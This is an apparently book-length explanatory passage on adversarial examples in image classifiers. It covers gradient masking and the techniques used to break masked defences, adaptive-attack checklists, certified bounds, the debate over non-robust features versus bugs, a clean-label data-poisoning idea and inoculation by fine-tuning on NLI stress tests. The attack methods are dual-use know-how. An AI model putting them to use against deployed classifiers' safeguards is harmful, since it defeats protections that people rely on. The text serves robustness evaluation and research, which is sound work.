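Suppose the new resizer rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32. Raising a pixel from 5 to 6 leaves the resizer's output at 0, so the "knife" score doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD, which steps in the direction of the gradient, stays where it started. The engineers record a failed attack. Yet adversarial examples may be easier to make than before, because raising a pixel from 14 to 17 now changes the resizer's output from 0 to 32.

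This is gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues showed how common it was. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. The team broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke one partially, with a 45% success rate. They could not refute the claims made for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

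They used a different technique for each cause of masking:

- Where a component has no usable gradient, as with rounding, they run the real component to compute the output but substitute a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can simply return its input unchanged. Substituting it in both places worked far less well or not at all.
- Where a component is random, they average the gradient over many random draws. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce a network that randomly switched off units to 0% accuracy. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step.
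- Where a defence repeats a computation so often that the gradient vanishes or explodes, they rewrite the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the loop.

They also list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of inputs.
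4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these signs could appear if the attack were working as well as it could. A white-box attacker, for instance, can always ignore the extra information and do what the black-box attacker did. Athalye and colleagues warn that some cases of masking may show none of these signs.

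Such signs can appear in a paper's own tables. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reports that its network kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under examples transferred from another network. In Xie and colleagues' results, the fast gradient sign method did worse with a larger budget against one classifier that had been through a form of adversarial training. Without the random resizer, that classifier scored 84.4% with a budget of 2, 87.4% with a budget of 5 and 90.2% with a budget of 10. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the same classifier to 0.9%, so the high scores reflected a weak attack.

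### Checklists and adaptive attacks

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist. Several items are simple tests of the attack itself. The tester doubles the number of steps and confirms that the success rate doesn't rise, then plots the success rate against the budget, raising the budget until the success rate reaches 100%. The tester also starts the search from several random points and tries at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the final label. A new attack should first succeed on a system known to be weak. Carlini and colleagues insist that the list is neither necessary nor sufficient, since some useless defences probably satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

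Their main advice is to use an adaptive attack, one that an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. Re-optimising an attack does not necessarily make it adaptive. If the engineers run the old PGD code against the resizer that rounds, they have re-optimised the attack but learned nothing about the system's robustness, because rounding gives PGD no useful gradient. They have to redesign the search, for example by giving it an approximate gradient, and redesign it again after each change to the system.

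Evaluators followed the advice, at least formally. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no papers proposing defences included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences using only known techniques, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Some of the original evaluators had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without tailoring it to the new one.

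Two of their lessons bear directly on finding a faulty component. The first is that in complicated defences, attacking one or two parts was often enough to break the whole defence, and attacks aimed at those parts were simpler and stronger. The second is that an attack needs a loss function that rises only when the attacker gets closer to the goal. Suppose the photo service's classifier scores each label independently and an engineer writes an attack that raises the score for "umbrella". Even a perfect search could push that score to 0.99 while "knife" stays at 0.93, and the service would still block the photo because the attack maximised the wrong quantity.

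Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, yet the most popular tool, AutoAttack, is automated. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks for convergence and mixture of attacks, including the gradient-free Square. The engineers can easily run the same fixed set of attacks before and after a swap. The set can still fail on a component that AutoAttack's designers never anticipated, so the engineers do best to treat it as a minimum and add an attack designed for the new component.

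Recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers test attacks on different models, with implementations of varying correctness and unequal amounts of computation, and warns that a model that looks robust under a poor attack may be easy to fool with a better one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still treats measured robustness as highly sensitive to the attack's configuration. Rando and colleagues argue that the problems for language models are less clearly defined than small changes to photos, and that evaluation is even harder.

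### Certified bounds

For some networks, researchers can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given budget around a given photo. Such a proof, or certificate, limits V from above, whereas an attack limits it from below. The true share then lies within an interval:

A_before − U_after ≤ true share ≤ U_before − A_after,

where A is the success rate that the best attack achieved and U is the highest rate that the proof allows.

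Suppose re-optimised attacks succeed on 90% of photos before a swap and 40% after it, so the measured share is 50 points. Without a proof for the old system, U_before is 100%. If the engineers can prove that at least 30% of the photos are safe in the new system, U_after is 70%. The true share is at least 90 − 70 = 20 points and at most 100 − 40 = 60 points. The lower bound holds even if the new component completely masks the gradient, because it does not depend on how well the attack worked after the swap.

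Certificates also have limits. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs to attacks where both were available, but noted that most proof techniques worked only on networks designed for them, and that checking an arbitrary network of even modest size was often computationally intractable. A proof covers only the photos that someone checked, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next upload. If it concerns the classifier alone, its bound applies to changes in the small picture the classifier receives, so to protect uploads the engineers would also have to show how much the resizer can enlarge a change.

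### Other attacks and other inputs

The fifth assumption can fail even when the first four hold. In Xie and colleagues' replay tests on Inception-v3, the random resizer raised accuracy by 96.9 points against the Carlini–Wagner attack but by only 19.4 points (from 33.0% to 52.4%) against the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 10. They attribute the difference to iterative attacks fitting closely to one network, while cruder single-step attacks transfer better. The resizer and the classifier were the same in both tests, so the resizer's contribution depends on the attack and can't be given as a single number.

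In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of dependence on a larger scale. They split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss function, the optimiser and the choice of a random starting point, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored. Across seven datasets, the best attacks depended heavily on the type of data, the threat model and whether the network had been through adversarial training. A swap often changes one of these, as adding adversarial training does, so the strongest attack before the swap may not be the strongest after it.

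The usual protection is to run several attacks and take the worst result for each photo. If one attack fools the service only on photos 1 to 50 and another only on photos 51 to 100, each succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all 100. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) criticises the common practice of running a fixed set of attacks at a single budget. It instead plots the worst result from a large pool of attacks at every budget, with one curve for each of four norms. Comparing two such curves, from before and after a swap, shows whether the new component helps at all budgets or only near 8/255.

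Even a varied set of attacks can't make up for a narrow set of photos. If all 100 test photos show kitchen knives on counters, the shares apply only to photos like these, and a hunting knife on grass could get past the system for a different reason. The engineers can test whether the shares hold for other photos by setting aside a different kind before they begin and repeating the swap on them.

### How the search selects its examples

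People use adversarial search because ordinary testing misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while an attacker who looks for it may find it quickly. However, adversarial search does not measure how often failures occur, so a service with a 90% attack success rate may still handle nearly every ordinary upload correctly.

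For the same reason, the kinds of failure that an attack turns up are not a fair sample of the system's weaknesses. Suppose that on 80 of the 100 knife photos, either faint stripes or a few bright dots would fool the classifier. PGD, which moves all the pixels together, ends with stripes on 76 of them and dots on 4. An engineer who counts the results might conclude that stripes are 19 times as serious. But the expected count for each pattern is

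n · r,

where n is the number of photos on which the pattern works and r is the chance that the search settles on it when it does. Here n is 80 for both patterns. The entire difference comes from r, which is 0.95 for stripes and 0.05 for dots and depends on the attack as well as the classifier. An attack that limits the number of changed pixels would probably report mostly dots. If the company fixed the stripes, PGD would find dots on all 80 photos.

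Replaying only the successful attacks also distorts the results. Many attacks stop as soon as they succeed, so an altered photo may have a "knife" score of 0.79, just under the threshold. A new resizer that nudges scores up or down at random would push many such photos back over 0.8. It would also push some failed attempts below 0.8, but engineers who kept only the successes would miss those, so they should replay every attempt. Continuing each attack until the classifier is confidently wrong also helps, as Carlini and colleagues advise for testing transfer.

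To test whether a pattern itself affects the scores, the engineers can add it to photos directly instead of searching for perturbations with PGD. They collect new knife photos, add faint stripes to a random half and random noise of the same size to the rest, and compare the scores. If the striped photos score much lower, the classifier is sensitive to stripes, whichever pattern PGD finds.

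## The non-robust features argument for blaming the training data

Adding faint stripes to new photos can show the engineers at the photo service that their classifier is sensitive to stripes, but not why training made it so. In the invented history of the service, the cause was the grain of the kitchen counters in the training photos. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that something similar explains much adversarial vulnerability in general. Their argument has three premises:

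1. Ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the label, on new images as well as old ones, but that a small perturbation can reverse.
2. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the network learns these patterns along with the ones people use.
3. An attacker who reverses the patterns changes the network's answer.

If the premises are true, a network can be easy to fool even though its training went exactly as intended, and the vulnerability comes from the data.

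### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are only two labels, y = +1 for "knife" and y = −1 for everything else. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, which they scale to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays useful when an attacker adds the worst perturbation δ within the budget to each image:

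E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even for γ = 0.

Suppose a classifier can use two invented features, each always equal to +1 or −1. The outline of the blade has the right sign on 90% of photos, so its usefulness is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The grain of the counter has the right sign on 95%, so its usefulness is 0.90. An attacker with a small budget can make the outline wrong on another 5% of photos, which lowers its usefulness to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, but can make the grain wrong on every photo, which lowers its usefulness to −1. Standard training depends only on usefulness before the attack, so it gives the grain at least as much weight as the outline. Adversarial training computes the loss on perturbed photos, so it depends on usefulness after the attack and discourages use of the grain.

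The definition also includes features that nobody would want to blame on the data. One example is the outline feature plus a term that is zero on every real photo but reacts strongly to some faint pattern that never occurs in photos. On the data, this sum is identical to the outline feature, so it is just as useful, but an attacker can reverse it by adding the faint pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes such mixtures, which Goh (2019) describes in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, but they reply that their experiments rule these out as the explanation. An attack on the added term would only add a pattern that real photos never contain, and a new network could not learn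 to recognise real objects from that.

### An optimal classifier that is easy to fool

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case that can be solved exactly. The images of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with centres μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier labels an image x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the measurements in x vary independently, the classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, so a measurement with a small mean still gets a large weight if its variance is much smaller.

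Suppose a typical knife photo measures 1 for outline, with a variance of 1, and 0.1 for grain, with a variance of 0.0004. The classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 1/1 = 1 for outline and 0.1/0.0004 = 250 for grain, and the photo's score is 1 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 26. If an attacker lowers the grain by 0.2, to −0.1, the score falls to 1 − 25 = −24. Because the score is now negative, the classifier no longer reports a knife. More training photos would not help, because the classifier already has the true means and variances.

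Adversarial training replaces each variance σ² with a larger one,

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances in the example become about 1.19 and 0.107, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.94. The same attack now lowers the score only from 0.93 to 0.75, so the photo keeps its label.

Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability in this model to a mismatch between two distances. A change of 0.2 in the grain is enormous by the distance that suits the data but tiny by the distance that limits the attacker. People chose the attacker's distance because it roughly matches what they notice. Under this account, a feature is non-robust only relative to a particular limit on the attacker's changes and a particular way of measuring them.

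### The relabelled training sets

The Gaussian case shows that the argument can work, but whether real photos contain such features is an empirical question. To test it, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features should predict the label correctly. They used CIFAR-10 and the following procedure:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photos.
2. Pick a target label for each training photo, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one, so that each cat becomes "deer".
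3. Use PGD to change the photo slightly until the network gives it the target label.
4. Store the altered photo with the target label.
5. Train a new network on the altered photos from scratch, and test it on unaltered test photos with their true labels.

The budget in step 3 was an L2 distance of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If that change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photo, each value shifts by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale. A cat in the fixed-rule set still looks like a cat to a person, who would consider the label "deer" wrong.

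| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photos in nine broad classes, such as dog and bird. Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The second network had never seen a correctly labelled deer in the fixed-rule set, but it recognised real deer and other objects far more often than chance. Only the perturbation connected the label "deer" to real deer, so it must have contained something that real deer photos also contain, which supports the first premise. The fixed-rule result also supports the second premise, because the network learned the faint patterns even though a clearly visible cat was enough to predict the label "deer" during training.

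The experiment changed the training set but kept the test photos and the standard training objective the same. Ilyas and colleagues tuned the training settings for each set, so some of them differed. On CIFAR-10, for example, they trained with randomly flipped and cropped copies of the photos for the random-target set but not for the fixed-target set. The difference between 63.3% and 43.7% therefore reflects more than the choice of targets. This does not affect the comparison of either result with chance.

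As a control, they built the same sets with an adversarially trained network in steps 1 and 3. Accuracy on the true labels fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for fixed targets. The fixed-target network scored 65.5% on the shifted labels, where "deer" counts as the right answer for a cat. It had learned to match the visible objects with their wrong labels, as a person would. The corresponding network from the main experiment scored only 16.2% on this test.

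*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeats the random-target experiment on five kinds of medical image, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on altered, relabelled images reached 59% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The first premise thus seems to hold far outside the photo collections on which Ilyas and colleagues tested it.

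### Robust feature leakage

Some of the 63.3% accuracy in the random-target experiment may come from robust features. When PGD pushes a cat towards "deer", it may also change the robust features a little, perhaps by making the outline very slightly more deer-like. Because the targets are random, the original outline is uncorrelated with the new label, so even a small change of this kind could help the new network recognise real deer.

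Goh (2019) developed a way to measure this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Ilyas and colleagues describe the test accuracy he obtained from leaked robust features in the random-target set as small. Their own control suggests it may not be negligible, since the random-target set built with an adversarially trained network gave 25.2% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. But that attack targeted the features an adversarially trained network uses, so it probably changed robust features more than the main experiment did.

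Leakage can't easily explain the fixed-target result. A network that relied on robust features in that experiment would learn to label cats as "deer" and would misclassify real cats. Leakage would have to outweigh the cat's robust features to raise accuracy on the true labels, yet the network reached 43.7%, far above chance. The medical experiment used random targets, so leakage may account for some of its accuracy.

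### The robustified training set

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training photos should make a network harder to fool, even with standard training. Nobody knows how to list the non-robust features of a photo, let alone delete them. Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training.
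2. Take a training photo x with label y, and record g(x), the values in the network's last layer before the output.
3. Start from a different training photo, chosen at random, and change its pixels by gradient descent until its values in that layer come as close as possible to g(x).
4. Store the result with the label y.
5. Train a new network on these images with standard training.

Step 3 minimises ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂ over the new image xᵣ. The result should contain the features that the adversarially trained network detects in x. Features that this network ignores should still come from the random starting photo, whose label is unrelated to y, so they should no longer predict y. This assumes that gradient descent does not change the ignored features.

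| Training | Unaltered photos | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photos | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified photos | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control photos made with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photos | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

All four rows give accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Replacing the training photos while keeping standard training raised accuracy under attack from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried the Carlini–Wagner loss to check that the attack was not too weak. Accuracy settled at about 48%.

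They take this as evidence that standard training alone does not produce vulnerable networks. The table also includes a second swap, which keeps the photos and changes the training procedure. At a budget of 0.25, replacing the photos gains about 44 points and replacing the training procedure gains about 78. At 0.5, the gains are about 22 and 71. An engineer who measured shares by swapping would therefore assign the larger one to the training procedure. Both results are compatible with the three premises, because the attack needs both non-robust features in the data and a training procedure that rewards the network for using them.

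### Whether the robustified set tests the data alone

The obvious objection is that the robustified photos come from an adversarially trained network. The second network went through standard training, but adversarial training determined what was kept in its photos. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment resembles distillation, in which engineers train one network to imitate another. They argue that the experiment still shows that the vulnerability is mainly a property of the dataset, because it changed only the training set.

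Two controls answer part of the objection. The results were the same when the second network had a different architecture from the first, so the images don't merely encode one network's weights. The control photos, made in the same way with an ordinary network, gave almost no robustness, so the processing alone doesn't explain the gain in robustness.

Neither control removes the dependence on adversarial training. The engineers at the photo service could not produce robustified photos without first training a robust classifier, and once they had that classifier they could use it directly. The experiment shows that some training set exists on which standard training gives a more robust network, but it doesn't show that the company collected its photos badly or that collecting them better would have produced such a set.

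Later tests also cast doubt on how well the procedure removes non-robust features from the photos. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robustified set, trained networks on it, and attacked them with AutoAttack. Training on the same images with random flips and crops, a routine change to the procedure, more than doubled accuracy under attack, from 8.24% to 19.49% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and from 4.27% to 12.37% at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

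Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found an even larger gap. A network with standard training on robustified photos kept 42.2% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255 the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. To find out why, they repeated the image-building procedure with the network trained on the robustified photos. The new images looked much more like those made with an ordinary network than those made with an adversarially trained one. They conclude that the robustified photos still contain non-robust features and that standard training learns them again.

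They attribute this to robust features being partly made of non-robust ones, and cite Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) on how closely the two kinds are entangled. If a visible outline is a combination of many faint patterns, removing all the patterns from a photo would also remove the outline. The robustified set would then be a poor reference version for a swap, because it would still contain some non-robust features. The modest robust accuracy would be weak evidence of how much vulnerability comes from the data.

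### Nakkiran's non-transferring examples

Nakkiran raised a different objection. He reasoned that PGD moves a photo towards the target class partly by adding features that are actually typical of that class. Airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that makes a network classify a dog as an airplane may make the photo slightly bluer. That would explain why a network can learn from PGD's examples, but other adversarial examples might still contain no such features.

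To find some, he changed the attack. He trained the target network f and an ensemble of ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀, which had the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. The attack then minimised

L(f, x, target label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label).

The first term rewards images that f classifies as the target label. The second penalises images that the other ten networks no longer label correctly. A change that makes the photo more like a real airplane would tend to affect all eleven networks, so the penalty discourages it.

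| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on f | Transfers to a freshly trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Penalised attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Penalised attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The penalised attack and PGD both used the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. The penalised attack fooled its target network almost as often as PGD did, but its examples hardly ever fooled a network outside the ensemble.

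Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment with both attacks. A new network trained on PGD's L∞ examples labelled 23.7% of ordinary test photos correctly, while one trained on the penalised examples labelled only 2.5% correctly. The second network scored 75.9% on the shifted labels, so it had learned the visible objects with their wrong labels and nothing useful from the perturbations. The L2 results were similar, with 33.2% for PGD and 2.8% for the penalised attack. Crawford and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2026. Accuracy in their experiment fell from 33.4% to 7.8% with fixed targets and from 62.0% to 11.3% with random ones.

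These examples fool a network without using features that help to recognise real objects. Nakkiran calls them bugs, meaning faults of one classifier. These bugs could still have different causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names one possible cause in its title. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

Nakkiran also derives an attack on training data from the original experiment. Training a network on photos of cats that PGD has pushed towards "deer", labelled "deer", produces a network that often recognises real deer. By symmetry, an attacker could keep the label "cat" on the altered photos and train a network that often calls real deer "cat". The training labels would all be correct and the changes hard to see, but by the original figures the network would give the shifted label 43.7% of the time.

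### The black and white squares

In Nakkiran's second example, the data have no fragile features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photo and either all white, with pixel values near +1, or all black, with values near −1. He adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and gives 10% of the images the wrong label.

Every white pixel is at least 0.9, so an attacker who changes each pixel by less than 0.9 can't make any of them negative. A classifier that adds up the pixels will therefore always tell white squares from black ones. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common image network, on 10,000 of these squares until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image.

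Nakkiran attributes this to overfitting. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to classify some white squares as black and others, which differ from them only by faint noise, as white. Its output must therefore change sharply over very short distances, and an attacker can exploit those changes. A network trained for only one pass over the images had not yet fitted the wrong labels and was robust.

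The training data is still partly at fault in the task that Nakkiran presents as a case of bugs, because the vulnerability requires both wrong labels and training long enough to fit them. The company could repair such a classifier by correcting the labels or by stopping training earlier, so either component would get a large share of the blame if it were swapped. The task excludes only the kind of data fault that Ilyas and colleagues describe, in which every label may be right and the fragile pattern really does predict it.

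### Existence and exclusivity

In the reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from non-robust features, only that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least some of the vulnerability. Fixing every bug would therefore not eliminate adversarial examples. They add that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between adversarial examples that transfer between networks and features that a new network can learn.

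A footnote in the original paper supports their account by saying that vulnerability may also arise in other ways and citing Nakkiran's construction. The main text is worded less carefully. It calls adversarial vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise, which many readers took to cover every case. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that they could have explained some parts more clearly.

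One of their arguments is weaker than it looks. They say that networks trained on the fixed-target set rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, and their own results support this, with 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. Nakkiran's L∞ version with ordinary PGD gave the opposite result, with 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. His network learned something from the perturbations but relied more on the visible objects. Which features dominate evidently depends on the perturbation budget and the training settings.

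These objections don't refute the weaker claim, but that claim is less useful to the engineers at the photo service. They want to know whether their altered knife photo works because of a useful pattern or a blind spot of one classifier, and they can't determine that just from knowing that both kinds of adversarial example exist.

Crawford and colleagues propose a way to sort individual examples. They train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random seed, average the outputs, and measure how far the average moves between the original photo and the altered one. They divide this by the typical distance between ordinary photos with the two labels. A result near 1 means the other networks classify the altered photo as a different object. A result near 0 means their average output barely changes, so Crawford and colleagues count the example as a bug.

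For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the share of successful PGD examples with a result below 0.1 fell from 64.3% at an L∞ budget of 1/255 to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most of the examples were bugs at the smallest budget, but at the standard budget of 8/255 nearly all of them changed features that the other networks also used.

Bugs are still common at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found one for 98.6% of photos. PGD tends to settle on features instead when the perturbation limit is large enough to reverse them. The measure also assumes that anything the five networks share comes from the data. They also share an architecture and a training procedure, so a quirk of either could be counted as a feature of the data.

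Changing the training procedure gives some independent support for separating bugs from non-robust features. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly. With SAM, the share of bugs at 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under that attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average L∞ change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. SAM apparently fixes many bugs but leaves the non-robust features as fragile as before.

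### Usefulness under other ways of learning

All the relabelling experiments so far trained networks on labelled photos. Li and colleagues argue that a really useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, so they tested three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar internal values for two altered copies of the same photo, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal values to see how well these separated the classes.

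They ran every method on the original photos, on robustified photos, and on photos that the same procedure had built with an ordinary network and that should contain mainly non-robust features. For each method, relative usefulness is

accuracy after training on the constructed photos / accuracy after training on the original photos.

The score of a feature type is its lowest relative usefulness across the three methods and ordinary supervised training. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, robust features scored 0.672 and non-robust features 0.134. Under supervised training alone, the non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet had a relative usefulness of 0.645. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning and are not real features of the objects.

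Taking the lowest score makes this a demanding test, since a feature fails if even one method can't use it. Diffusion training, for instance, adds noise to every photo, which could hide a faint pattern that is really there. The results do show that a feature's usefulness depends on the training objective as well as on the data. Li and colleagues found the same thing in the opposite direction, using non-robust features extracted from a network trained by contrastive learning. Another contrastive network reached 60% accuracy with these features, while a supervised one reached only 19%. Each objective seems to favour its own fragile patterns, so blaming the photos alone leaves out part of the cause.

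### Whether non-robust features are defects

Even if a fragile pattern is in the photos and predicts the label, a classifier may not be at fault for using it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks the debate has relied too much on the distinction between signal and noise. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features are not just noise, but it doesn't follow that they are signal. Buckner adds a third category, the artefact, which can be useful for prediction even though the processing method helped create it.

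One of his examples is a lens flare, which carries information about the position and brightness of the light sources in a scene. But its shape depends on the lens as much as on the lights, and nobody at the scene would have seen it. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks the position of the jump but gives the wrong value for the signal there. A non-robust feature could likewise result from an interaction between the photos and the way a network processes them.

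A feature that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Buckner points out that some birds have an extra kind of colour receptor, which lets them see strong, real contrasts in plumage that looks plain to humans. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. A film director might add lens flares deliberately, while an astronomer measuring a star would want them gone.

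On the medical image dataset PathMNIST, Mouton and colleagues' ordinary network scored 88.6% on normal test images and their adversarially trained one scored 76.1%. On images altered by blur, noise and similar changes, the ordinary network averaged 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. Mouton and colleagues recommend keeping non-robust features where accuracy on familiar images matters most, and avoiding them where the images may change or a doctor has to understand the decision. The adversarially trained network's gain on altered images may not carry over to images from another hospital, because they tested only artificial changes and that network may have differed in more than its use of non-robust features.

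Buckner suggests ways to get better at telling artefacts from real features. Researchers could classify non-robust features and trace each type to the design choices that produce it. They could also triangulate, as sociologists do when no single survey method is reliable, and trust a feature more if several different learning methods find it independently. Li and colleagues' comparison of four training objectives is in effect such a test, and the non-robust features did badly in it.

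Buckner's third suggestion is to intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. While living in Germany, he got visual migraines only when he cycled through a certain forest in bright sun. The migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but treating it would not have changed the forest. He doesn't strictly require this test, since some sciences may manage with patterns that hold across many situations even if nobody can manipulate them.

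## Telling a gap in the data from a limit of the model

Ilyas and colleagues built whole new training sets to test whether the data were at fault. Language researchers have an easier method, which is to train a finished model further on a few hundred extra examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed it in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to find out why models do badly on challenge sets such as Jia and Liang's reading test.

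A low score on a challenge set has at least two possible explanations. The original training data may have contained nothing like the challenge examples, or the model may be unable to learn what they require. The repairs differ greatly in cost. If the photo service misses half-folded pocket knives because its training photos contained none, the company may need only a hundred new photos, but if its network can't learn to recognise them however many photos it sees, the company needs a different network.

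### Inoculation and its three outcomes

The name compares the model to a patient who receives a small dose of a pathogen. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the original training set.
2. Measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge test set.
3. Fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training, on a small number of challenge examples that are not in the test set.
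4. Measure both accuracies again.

Write O for the accuracy on the original test set before fine-tuning, and C₀ and C₁ for the accuracy on the challenge test set before and after it. The gap is O − C₀, and the share of the gap that fine-tuning closes is

(C₁ − C₀) / (O − C₀).

If a model scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the challenge test, fine-tuning that raises the challenge score to 77% closes 90% of the gap (27 of 30 points).

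| Outcome | Challenge test | Original test | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recovery | Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original data lacked variety |
| 2. No change | Stays low | Stays high | The model has a fundamental weakness |
| 3. Conflict | May or may not rise | Falls | The two datasets contradict each other in some way, for example in how often each label occurs |

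Liu and colleagues add that results can fall between these outcomes, and that the data and the model can both be at fault.

Inoculation is a swap experiment whose reference version is the old training data plus a few challenge examples. The challenge test set stays the same, so it works as a replayed attack.

### The stress tests and Adversarial SQuAD

Five of the six challenge sets in the 2019 experiments concern natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Naik and colleagues built these five sets in 2018 as "stress tests" for models trained on MultiNLI, a large standard collection of premise-hypothesis pairs.

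| Stress test | Challenge examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Recovery |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Recovery |
| Spelling errors | A misspelt word, such as "ordets" | No change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | No change |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs of sentences about quantities | Conflict |

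Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two NLI networks, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, on up to 1,000 examples from each set. With 100 examples, less than 0.03% as many as in the MultiNLI training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on word overlap and on negation. On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the decomposable attention model did so with 750, but both became much worse at ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

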